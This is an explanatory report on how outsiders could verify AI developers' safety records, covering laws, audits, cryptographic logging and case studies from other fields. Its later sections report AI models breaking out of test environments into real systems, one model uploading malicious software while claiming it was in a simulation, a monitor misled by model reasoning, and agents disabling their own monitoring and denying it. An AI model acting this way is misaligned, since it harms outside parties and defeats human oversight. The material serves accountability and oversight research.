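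Large developers must publish a safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the laws). It describes how the company sets danger thresholds, reviews its risk assessments before deciding to release a model, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents. The company must follow the framework and review it every year. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a model, it also publishes a transparency report that summarises its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

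States receive some information that the public doesn't. In California and Illinois, large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, because a company may use a powerful model internally long before release. Developers also report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois. In New York, companies must file disclosures as well as publish risk documents and report incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*. The state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules and enforce them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes.

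California and Illinois forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and they forbid large developers from misstating how well they follow their frameworks. Both laws exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must keep the unredacted versions for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material they removed and why.

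Only Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside auditor, every year from 2028. California and New York have no equivalent duty, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. As passed by the state Senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying or insist that the auditor read sensitive files on its premises.

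The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied and explains any material departures. The report also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over safety. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives a redacted copy, whereas signatories of the EU code must generally give the AI Office unredacted Model Reports.

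Illinois will need people qualified to carry out these audits. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that helped with the Illinois bill, describes two new California laws. One starts work on standards for AI auditors, and the other creates a public register and bans unregistered firms from offering AI audits. There is a separate dispute over whether auditors paid by developers can be independent.

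### How much verifying is in "trust but verify"?

SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which proposed a "trust but verify" approach. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a long analysis of how to put this approach into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, because companies have much of the expertise. Government bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims. The aim is to produce evidence for later policy, since acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could leave people exposed to serious harm.

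Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no mechanism for verifying that companies keep their commitments and no standard for whether those commitments are good enough. The group adds that a company that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a released system wouldn't have to reduce it. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law's accountability provisions as "vague", partly because the law requires neither an independent audit nor traceability.

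The critics have the stronger argument about records. California officials routinely receive summaries and incident reports, and they can't tell from a summary whether a developer abandoned a test run. The law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations, and if the state has reason to suspect a false statement, the attorney general can sue over it and seek internal documents in the case. But a misleading summary could go unchallenged if no employee reports it.

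Singer and colleagues agree that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. They also note that the state still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. That decision will largely determine whether anyone can check them, since a company can hardly break a promise to "conduct appropriate testing". Some of the people behind the analysis have since joined organisations with a direct interest in the outcome. One author now works at Anthropic, another works at the California office that receives the incident reports, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

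### A voluntary accord and a certificate

At the federal level, companies have made promises instead. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which includes internal controls, outside audits and board-level review. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

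*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, by 31 December 2026, each company has agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the five dated commitments is to publish the auditor's findings. In January, an outsider could therefore confirm that a company has hired an auditor, but might have to wait indefinitely to learn anything from the audit.

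Companies can also point to a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. To earn one, a company needs policies, assigned responsibilities, procedures for assessing risks and impacts, internal audits and regular management reviews. A certification body examines this management system, usually by sampling records, and returns for periodic checks. The certificate shows that the system met the standard within a stated scope, but not that the company followed its procedures for a particular release or reached a good decision. If the sepsis tool's developer held a certificate, an outsider would know that it had a procedure for reviewing risks, but the auditors might not have examined the file on version 3.2.

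| Instrument | Record required | When it must exist | Who may see it | Who checks its truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management and test records, change history, logs | Before sale (logs during use), from December 2027 or August 2028 | Regulators, and rights bodies through them | Mostly the provider; notified bodies for some systems; regulators if they investigate |
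| EU AI Act, fundamental-rights assessment | Deployer's account of possible harms and responses | Before first use, from December 2027 | Regulators, who receive the results | No routine outside check |
| EU Code of Practice | Framework and Model Report | Model Report at release, or up to 15 working days later | AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | AI Office and, in most cases, outside evaluators |
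| California SB 53 | Framework and transparency report | Report by release; in force now | Public, with redactions | No routine check; attorney general can sue |
| New York RAISE Act | Framework, risk documents and state filings | From January 2027 | Public, and the state for filings | Department of Financial Services, with no required audit |
| Illinois Act | Framework, transparency report and annual audit report | Transparency reports from 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Public and state, with redactions; auditor, without | Independent auditor |
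| White House accord | Roadmap and internal standards | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Public for the roadmap | External auditor, with no deadline |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management procedures and records of their use | Before certification | Certification body; others usually see only the certificate | Certification body, by sampling |

### Which of the six claims could each regime test?

An outsider testing the claim that a model "passed a risk and ethics review before release" would have the most success checking whether a risk review took place, because the EU rules and the three state laws all require some record of one. They would find little in any of these laws about an ethics review. The EU's fundamental-rights assessment covers part of what an ethics review would, but the deployer produces it, and it reveals little about what the developer discussed.

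The EU regimes also provide the best evidence of whether the review came before the decision. High-risk providers will have to date their test reports, and signatories of the code must explain how they decided to proceed. Under the state laws, a company can publish its transparency report on launch day, weeks after it made the decision. An Illinois auditor could determine which came first by comparing the published report with internal files.

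It is harder to test whether the reviewers were competent, independent and properly informed. The Illinois auditor will assess whether senior safety staff have real authority, and the AI Office can question a chatbot maker's employees during an inspection. But none of these regimes specifically requires minutes or a record of dissent.

The EU code is the best of these rules for judging whether a developer's reasoning is sound, because it requires a written justification that officials can examine alongside a sample of results. Under the state laws, readers get only a summary, which may leave out the steps that connect the tests to the conclusion.

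Illinois will test most directly whether a developer did what it promised, because the auditor compares the company's conduct with its own framework. The auditor would learn whether the developer met a condition attached to one release only if the framework required it or the auditor happened to check that release. In the EU, the change history and logs could show whether the provider of a high-risk system built in a required safeguard and whether it worked, if somebody requests the logs before they are deleted.

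Only tests by someone other than the developer come close to showing whether a system is acceptably safe. The EU provides for such tests through notified bodies for some products, and through outside evaluators and the Commission's own experts for the most powerful models. In Illinois, a company could get a perfect audit result even if its framework set the danger threshold far too high.

The White House accord can't yet support any of the six claims about a particular model. An ISO certificate makes it somewhat more likely that a review took place, because the company had a procedure that called for one.

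## Can an outsider tell whether a record is genuine, complete and made at the time?

Suppose a regulator demands the file on the sepsis tool, and the developer sends the board minutes of 16 February. The minutes come from the developer's own computers, and its own software dated them. Before relying on them, the regulator needs to know whether the board produced this text and nobody has changed it since (authenticity), whether somebody wrote it in February or in June after a complaint (timing), and whether the file leaves anything out, such as a second meeting at which the specialist repeated her objection (completeness).

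A record can fail any one of these three tests and still pass the other two. Board members can sign genuine minutes that carry the wrong date, and genuine, correctly dated minutes can come from a file with half its contents missing. Cryptography now works well for checking authenticity and fairly well for checking timing, but it does little to show completeness, which an outsider can test only against records that the developer doesn't control.

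A digital signature helps show who approved a document. The signer's computer combines the text with a secret key to produce a code, which anyone can check with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this text, but not that the key's owner read it or that nobody else had the key. It also doesn't stop the same people from signing a different version later, so a record needs further protection.

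### How a hash chain exposes edits

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common choice, the fingerprint is 64 characters long. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. A hash chain uses these fingerprints to tie the entries of a log together. The logging prototype by Ojewale and colleagues uses one, and the procedure is short:

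1. The log opens with a fixed starting value. The prototype uses the word "GENESIS".
2. For the first entry, the software computes a fingerprint from the entry, its time and the starting value, and stores it with the entry.
3. For every later entry, it computes a fingerprint from the entry, its time and the previous entry's fingerprint.
4. At regular intervals, the developer sends the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as a regulator or customer, who keeps it.

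In symbols:

fingerprint *n* = hash(entry *n*, time *n*, fingerprint *n* − 1)

Each fingerprint therefore depends on everything before it. Suppose that in May, after a patient dies, somebody at the developer changes the number of misplaced older patients in the raw results of 9 February from eight to two. The edited entry no longer matches its stored fingerprint. An auditor can find the mismatch by recalculating the whole chain. The prototype includes a program that does this and reports where the first mismatch occurs.

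A more careful forger would also replace that fingerprint and all the later ones, which would make the log consistent again. But its last fingerprint would differ from the one the hospital received on 2 March. The table shows this for five of the records, with invented and shortened fingerprints:

| Record | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation plan, 26 January | 4c91 | 4c91 |
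| Raw results, 9 February | a07e | d35b |
| Board minutes, 16 February | 2f68 | 71ca |
| Decision memo, 18 February | e913 | 0ba6 |
| Release log, 2 March | 1b8c (the hospital has a copy) | 9e44 |

Without the hospital's copy, nobody outside the company could detect the careful forgery.

Hash chains take very little computing time. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) measured tens of microseconds per event for a free logging library. The library detected every change in 2,000 randomised trials that altered, reordered, inserted or deleted events. This result follows from the mathematics of hash chains, so the trials mainly show that the software works as intended.

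Entries at the end of a log are easier to remove, because the shorter chain that remains is still valid. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that keeps the chain's length and last fingerprint in a separate file. This reveals the removal only if the separate file survives, and a forger who controls the machine could change both the file and the log. A developer that sends out fingerprints only once a month can also rewrite up to a month of entries before the next one is due.

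A log can also lose entries when no one has tampered with it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) tested what happens when several programs write to the same ledger at once. The ledger lost 9.66% of records with two programs writing and 31.32% with eight, without any warning. A hash chain built from the surviving entries would pass every check. One remedy is for each program to number its events before sending them, so an auditor can see which numbers are missing.

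A developer can send out fingerprints without revealing the documents, since nobody can work backwards from a fingerprint to the text. Very predictable documents are an exception. If the only possible texts for the minutes were "approved" and "rejected", an outsider could fingerprint both words and see which one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before fingerprinting it.

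### Fixing the date

The time in each entry normally comes from the developer's own clock, which the developer can change. A trusted timestamp comes from an outside service instead. The developer sends the service a document's fingerprint, and the service adds the time, signs the two together and returns them. Anyone can then check that the document existed by that time, even though the service never received the document itself.

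The document may still be older than its timestamp. Somebody could write the minutes on 10 February, before the board met, and have them stamped on the 16th. To rule this out, the author has to include something nobody could have known earlier, such as a random number that the regulator sent out that morning. If a team stamps its records only at the end of a project, nobody can tell from the stamp whether the notes were written in January or reconstructed in the final week. *Separation of Duties* therefore cites compliance guidance that systems should create each record when the event happens.

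Timestamps are especially useful for test thresholds. If the sepsis tool's developer had stamped its evaluation plan on 26 January, it could not have moved the 1% limit after seeing the results of 9 February. However, a dishonest team could stamp three plans, with limits of 0.2%, 1% and 3%, and later reveal the one that suited the result. The plan should therefore go to a single outsider who can count how many plans the team submits. Even then, the team could have run the test secretly on 20 January and written the plan after seeing the result.

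An outsider can prevent a developer from secretly rehearsing for a test by choosing the test data last. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this order for auditing language models. The auditor first fixes what to measure and which range of scores counts as a pass. The developer then commits to the exact model, much as it would by sending out a fingerprint, and the auditor chooses the test data only after that. This order prevents the developer from tailoring the model to the test and the auditor from changing the passing range after seeing the score. For the sepsis tool, the hospital could draw the 2,000 cases from its own archive, as long as the developer had never had access to them.

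### Proving which model produced a result

An outsider with the plan and the results still has to trust that the results came from the model on sale. One way to check is hardware attestation, which relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that even the computer's administrator can't read or alter. The processor takes a fingerprint of the software inside and signs a report with its own secret key. Outsiders can trace the signature to the manufacturer. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of this evidence depends on how well the sealed area works, whether the reference fingerprints are current and how far people trust the manufacturer's system.

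In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used attestation to run safety tests when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The auditor sends encrypted test questions and code, and the developer sends an encrypted model. Inside the sealed area, the software decrypts both, runs the test and produces a signed statement linking the result to fingerprints of the model, code and questions. The statement goes into a public log. The developer never sees the questions and the auditor never sees the model, but a customer can later check that a reply comes from the model that was tested.

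Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow and expensive. It tested a compressed version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Processing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. Much of the difference arose because the sealed area ran on general-purpose processors, and the researchers expect an overhead of perhaps fivefold on suitable graphics chips. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed one, so a score for one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

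Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to trust a chip maker. They let someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype for proving which model produced a reply. The provider commits to its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It then attaches to each reply a proof that those weights produced it. An evaluator could use this to confirm that customers are getting the same model the evaluator tested.

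*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives performance figures for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. A single Nvidia H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes, and a recipient can check it in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. The whole process uses 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), while FlashProve would need about nine seconds.

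Proving every reply would still be too expensive for most services, but proving one in 1,000 would add less than 10% to the computing bill. The software is also new. Pogorelec notes that the paper, the machine-checked protocol and the running code are separate versions, and that Anthropic doesn't promise they all match.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover test scores. With zkLLMPoT, an auditor could ask for proof of how a model scored on a set of dangerous requests, or of the gap in its performance between two groups of people. Liang and colleagues timed the models' main operations one by one. Proving them took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second.

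Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder, because the proof has to cover every training step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers a light form of training that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Each step took 17 to 31 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps would take two to four days if the developer proved them one at a time. Checking the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds.

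There is a design, but no working system, for proving the full training of the largest models. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes that developers publish fingerprints of their data, architecture and starting weights, then add fingerprints of intermediate results as training proceeds. Once an auditor had signed the end of this log, the developer would have to prove randomly chosen steps. An earlier analysis put the overhead of proving training at about 500,000-fold. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add only 2–10% to the cost of training, and that a proof of concept is about three years away. They also list 13 problems to be solved first.

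Some less demanding methods provide weaker evidence. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes one in which several providers repeat the same calculation, which works if at least one of them is honest. Other methods compare traces of a model's internal activity or replay saved stages of its training, and give statistical evidence instead of proof.

### Records that nobody made

Hash chains, timestamps, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs protect what somebody entered, whether or not it was true. If a secretary invents the minutes of a meeting and logs them the same day, the hash chain will preserve the false minutes and the timestamp will confirm their date. An attested test can give the correct score on badly chosen questions.

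These methods also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters didn't run on the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback, where roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged messages. A hash chain protecting that log would have shown no fault. Somebody had to go back to the raw transcripts to find the gap.

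Outsiders can look for gaps through reconciliation, which means comparing a file with independent records of the same events. They should do this in both directions. They can look for the sepsis test of 9 February on the cloud provider's bill, where a matching job helps to show that the test took place. They can also check that the file contains a result for each test job on the bill. If the bill shows five jobs in early February and the file contains one result, the developer needs to explain the other four.

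| Independent record | Who may hold it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Record of computing use | Cloud provider | Training or test runs missing from the file |
| Code history | Code-hosting company | Changes after the review, or a safeguard that nobody built |
| Calendars and travel records | Board members and their other employers | A meeting that never took place, or an absent "attendee" |
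| Invoices | Outside experts and test suppliers | A commissioned report that the developer left out |
| Product logs | The hospital | A different version in use, or incidents nobody reported |

The value of each record depends on who controls it. A developer can edit its own calendars, and programmers can set the date on a code change by hand. Code history is therefore better evidence if a separate company recorded when each change arrived. Large AI companies that run their own data centres may have no outside bill for a particular computing job. Mismatches between records can have innocent causes, such as a test that crashed early or a meeting that was rescheduled.

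For large training runs, outsiders may need to create their own record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a developer who produces all the commitments could fabricate a consistent set for calculations that never took place. They propose that auditors install their own device on the network between the computers to take fingerprints of the traffic during training. The device couldn't capture communication inside a single machine.

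### How many projects to check

Reconciling one release can take days, so an outsider who has to cover hundreds of projects will usually check a sample. Suppose a share *p* of projects has no review on file, and the outsider picks *n* projects at random. Each pick has a 1 − *p* chance of landing on a project with a review, so the chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of projects are missing a review, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For the same chance, the outsider would need 29 projects if 10% were missing a review and 299 if 1% were. These figures assume a very large number of projects, and the sample can be slightly smaller when there are fewer. If ten out of 200 projects were missing a review, a sample of 51 would be enough.

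An outsider who checks 59 randomly chosen projects and finds no gaps has good evidence that fewer than 5% of reviews are missing, but a missing review of an important project could still go unnoticed. If one project out of 200 has no review, a random sample of 59 has only a 30% chance of including it. Checking all the riskiest releases and sampling the rest is therefore better.

The calculation fails if the list of projects is incomplete. A developer with 200 projects could give the auditor a list of 180 and leave out the 20 that nobody reviewed. Even a check of all 180 would then find no missing reviews. The auditor should build the list from outside records, such as computing bills and customer contracts. The developer should also have to send out fingerprints of its files before it learns which projects are in the sample, since staff could otherwise create missing records after learning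 which projects were chosen.

An outsider with two independently compiled lists of projects can even estimate how many projects are on neither. Suppose computing bills reveal 50 projects and customer contracts reveal 40, with 20 on both lists. The contracts then cover 20 of the 50 projects found through the bills, or 40%. If they also cover 40% of all projects, there are about 100 in total, of which about 30 are on neither list. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations this way. The estimate will be too low if the same projects tend to be missing from both lists, as they would be if a company was hiding them.

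### Anthropic's search for missing incidents

A company with full access to its own records can also get its list of incidents wrong. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched its records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs. It started on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which models had gained access to outside organisations' real systems. A misconfiguration had left an internet connection open in tests that should have had none. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed the intrusions.

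The review covered runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, and it relied on a search by AI agents. The company later disclosed that the search had missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts recorded a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026. The earliest incidents in the July report were from April.

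Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The wider search is more reassuring mainly because it relied much less on guessing which tests had internet access. Finding the four known incidents again is weak evidence of how many others it might have missed. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the staff who designed this one already knew what those four looked like. Planting invented incidents among the transcripts would be a stronger test. If the search found all 59 of the incidents planted, Anthropic could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5%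 of incidents like them.

Staff had to reassemble the records for an outside reader, which revealed that transcripts were missing. A regulator could get some of the same benefit by asking two teams at a company to compile the same file separately and then comparing the results.

### When AI writes the paperwork

A language model can now write a year's worth of convincing minutes in an afternoon, including objections, replies and a changed decision. The effort of faking records no longer deters AI developers, so even a detailed record is weaker evidence of a proper review than it used to be. Nobody knows how often developers have fabricated safety records this way.

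When records are easy to write, dates and outside records matter more. A forger who starts work after an accident would have to match fingerprints that other people already hold. At the hospital, the invented objection would also have to fit the nurses' rota. Someone who fakes each review on schedule would have matching fingerprints, but the fakes would still have to fit the rota.

AI can also produce inaccurate records when nobody intends to deceive. Software that summarises a board meeting may write fuller minutes than a tired secretary would, yet reduce the specialist's objection to "the board discussed older patients". An outsider can check this only if the company keeps the recording or transcript. It also helps to know which system drafted the minutes and who corrected them. An AI agent's account of its own work can also be false. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their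 own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that weakened safety monitoring and then denied it.

AI also makes it easier for an outsider to check records. It can compare all the minutes with the calendars and find that a board member who supposedly objected was on leave that day. It can also find the same paragraph in the reviews of 40 different products. Human auditors rarely have time to read a whole archive, so they would miss many of these problems.

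But a false explanation in the file can mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic tested one of its AI monitors on transcripts of the first three incidents. In one of them, a model called Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public code library while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% when the researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left its actions and their results. In another incident, though, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused.

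Anthropic's own staff had also relied too heavily on what the models wrote. In July they reported that the models had believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, the staff concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that view despite considerable evidence against it. The transcripts were genuine and made at the time, but the models' explanations in them were unreliable.

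An auditor who uses AI to review development records could have it read the file twice, once with the developer's explanations and once with only the raw results, dates and code changes. The auditor should look more closely at any conclusions that differ between the two readings. The auditor should also plant some contradictions to see how many the AI finds, and search the file for hidden instructions meant to influence an AI reviewer's conclusions. People still need to follow up what the AI finds, since a wrong date in meeting minutes is often just a typing error.

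## How closely do safety records match practice in fields that have checked?

Outsiders have seldom been able to compare an AI developer's review files with what its reviewers did, so there are no figures for how often the two differ. Researchers and inspectors have compared records with practice in surgery, drug trials, military aviation and car manufacturing. The records were mostly reliable on simple facts, such as the date a patient died, but much less reliable on discussions and judgements.

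### Ticked boxes in the operating theatre

The World Health Organization introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team should stop and go through it aloud three times: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Each tick records a short conversation, like an entry in a committee's minutes.

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared checklist records with video and audio recordings of 45 operations in one gynaecological theatre in Copenhagen. During each operation, a nurse ticked off completed items on the 28-item checklist in the patient's electronic record. Three researchers assessed the videos and counted an item as done only if somebody said it aloud at the right stage. The teams had completed 89% of the items according to the nurses' ticks, but only 47% according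 to the videos.

| Checklist item | Heard on video | Ticked in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, before the anaesthetic | 45 of 45 | 39 of 45 |
| Planned procedure, before the first cut | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 2 of 45 | 31 of 45 |
| Team members introduce themselves | 3 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| Needles, instruments and sponges counted at the end | 15 of 36 | 42 of 42 |

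The strict scoring explains part of the gap. Staff counted the sponges in every operation, but often too early to qualify, and they checked the anaesthesia machine without announcing it. A tick for these items often meant somebody had done the work silently or at another time. The nurses also missed some checks that took place, including six identity checks.

Unlike checks that can be done silently, introductions have to be spoken, so observers can hear whether they happened. The published figures imply that nurses ticked the introductions box in all three operations where the researchers heard introductions, and in 40 of the 42 where they didn't. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.05 (100% ÷ 95%), so an outsider who sees the tick learns almost nothing about whether the team made introductions.

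The study covered one room whose staff had agreed to the filming, so its percentages may not hold elsewhere. But other hospitals have had similar problems. In *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) collected 854 direct observations from ten hospitals in a state where hospitals had described the checklist as standard practice. Compliance fell short and varied between surgical specialties. In another study, of gynaecological surgery, *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, 93% of patients' charts contained the form, but staff had filled in every item on only 22%.

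Completing a checklist, rather than just having the form on file, may matter to patients. The same study cites van Klei and colleagues, who found that the odds of death were 56% lower when staff completed the checklist, with no clear benefit when they left it incomplete. Some of this difference may arise because teams skip items more often in emergencies, when patients are already in more danger.

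Poor records can also mislead researchers about whether a safety measure works. When Ontario made the checklist compulsory, 101 hospitals reported using it in 98% of operations, but deaths and complications didn't fall. As Møller and colleagues recount, critics objected that the 98% was self-reported, that staff had received no formal training and that the study period was short. Without observers in the room, nobody could tell whether the checklist had failed or staff had hardly used it.

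### Trial data and patients' charts

In a drug trial, hospitals report each patient's results to the sponsor, usually a company or university. Monitors then visit the hospitals to compare the reported data with the original medical charts, a check called source data verification. Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues (2014) analysed 1,168 completed trials from 53 sponsors in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, and found that these checks led to corrections in a median of 1.1% of the data. On-site monitoring took up to a quarter of a trial's budget. Many of the researchers worked for drug companies, which would save money if regulators accepted fewer checks.

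Academic trials have produced similar results. In a British trial described in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012), monitors checked all the important data for all 533 patients. They found 29 deaths missing from the database and 13 conflicting dates of death, but the estimated effect on survival stayed the same to two decimal places. The errors were spread evenly across both treatment groups, so they largely cancelled out.

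Embleton-Thirsk, Deane and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial*, describe an even larger data check, for a trial of an ovarian cancer drug. It took 594 visit days at 63 hospitals and produced 3,253 queries. The check didn't change the main estimate, that patients on the drug got worse or died at 57% of the rate of those on placebo.

When people rechecked the evidence, judgements changed more than dates did. In the British trial, the new treatment appeared to multiply the odds that a tumour would shrink by 2.45 before the check and by 1.67 afterwards. Most of the difference came from the CT scans, because the monitors found 125 that were missing from the original data. For the ovarian cancer drug, independent radiologists reread the scans without knowing who had received it, and the 57% became 64%. The drug still looked effective, but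 rereading the scans changed the estimate more than all the checking of forms did.

A low correction rate can also mean that the monitors missed errors. Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, reviewed 28 articles and found no absolute measure of the checks' accuracy, even though the checks cost an estimated 25% to 40% of a trial's budget. In the British trial, monitors missed four ineligible patients whom the original team had already identified. *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture* cites an average of 976 errors per 10,000 fields (9.8%) in published audits that compared databases with original records, almost nine times the 1.1% in Sheetz and colleagues' analysis. The trials and definitions differ, so these figures can't show how many errors the monitors missed, but 1.1% probably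 underestimates the total error rate in trial data.

Site visits can also miss fraud. Tudur Smith and colleagues cite a stroke trial in which one centre fabricated data on 438 patients. On-site monitoring didn't detect it, but a central check of the data did. Comparing the chart with the form is much better at detecting careless mistakes than fraud, because a forger who controls both can make them agree.

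### A safety case that nobody questioned

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An exposed hot pipe had ignited leaking fuel (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). Eighteen months before the fire, the aircraft's maker, BAE Systems, and the defence ministry had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet and concluded that the aircraft was safe. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

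The official inquiry, Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had missed the most serious dangers. The file did list a fire caused by the hot duct, as hazard H73, but nobody had properly assessed it. According to the inquiry's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE had left this hazard and many others "Open" and "Unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards were still open.

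The ministry's project team, which was the customer, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as independent adviser, could both have caught this. The ministry accepted the work with little challenge, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports that one of the people responsible for independent assurance had signed off BAE's reports, or approved their sign-off, without reading them.

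According to the inquiry, almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork, as Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* describes. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. Such conclusions are easier to reach afterwards, but H73 concerned the duct that started the fire. Even a reader who knew little about aircraft could have asked why anyone was signing off a file with open hazards.

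### Borrowed stamps at Nissan

Japanese carmakers inspect new cars on behalf of the transport ministry, and only certified inspectors may do the final checks. At Nissan, each inspector confirmed the work with a personal name stamp. In October 2017, the ministry announced that uncertified workers had done checks at five of six plants and that the paperwork carried certified inspectors' stamps. Nissan recalled 1.2 million cars, according to DW's *Nissan recalls all cars sold in Japan* (2017).

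In November, Nissan (2017) told the ministry that trainees had borrowed the stamps and that some plants kept a ledger of who had borrowed which one. The practice was normal at many plants by the 1990s and may have started at one of them in 1979. Supervisors let trainees inspect cars once they judged them competent, so many of the cars probably did get a real inspection, but the records were false about who had carried it out.

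Regular audits missed this for decades because the plants prepared for them. Foremen moved trainees to other work or gave them inspectors' badges. This misled the ministry, Nissan's headquarters and the assessors who granted the company its ISO certificates. The ministry discovered the practice on 18 September 2017, during an on-site inspection outside its regular audits. Even then, some employees gave false answers and altered or deleted documents.

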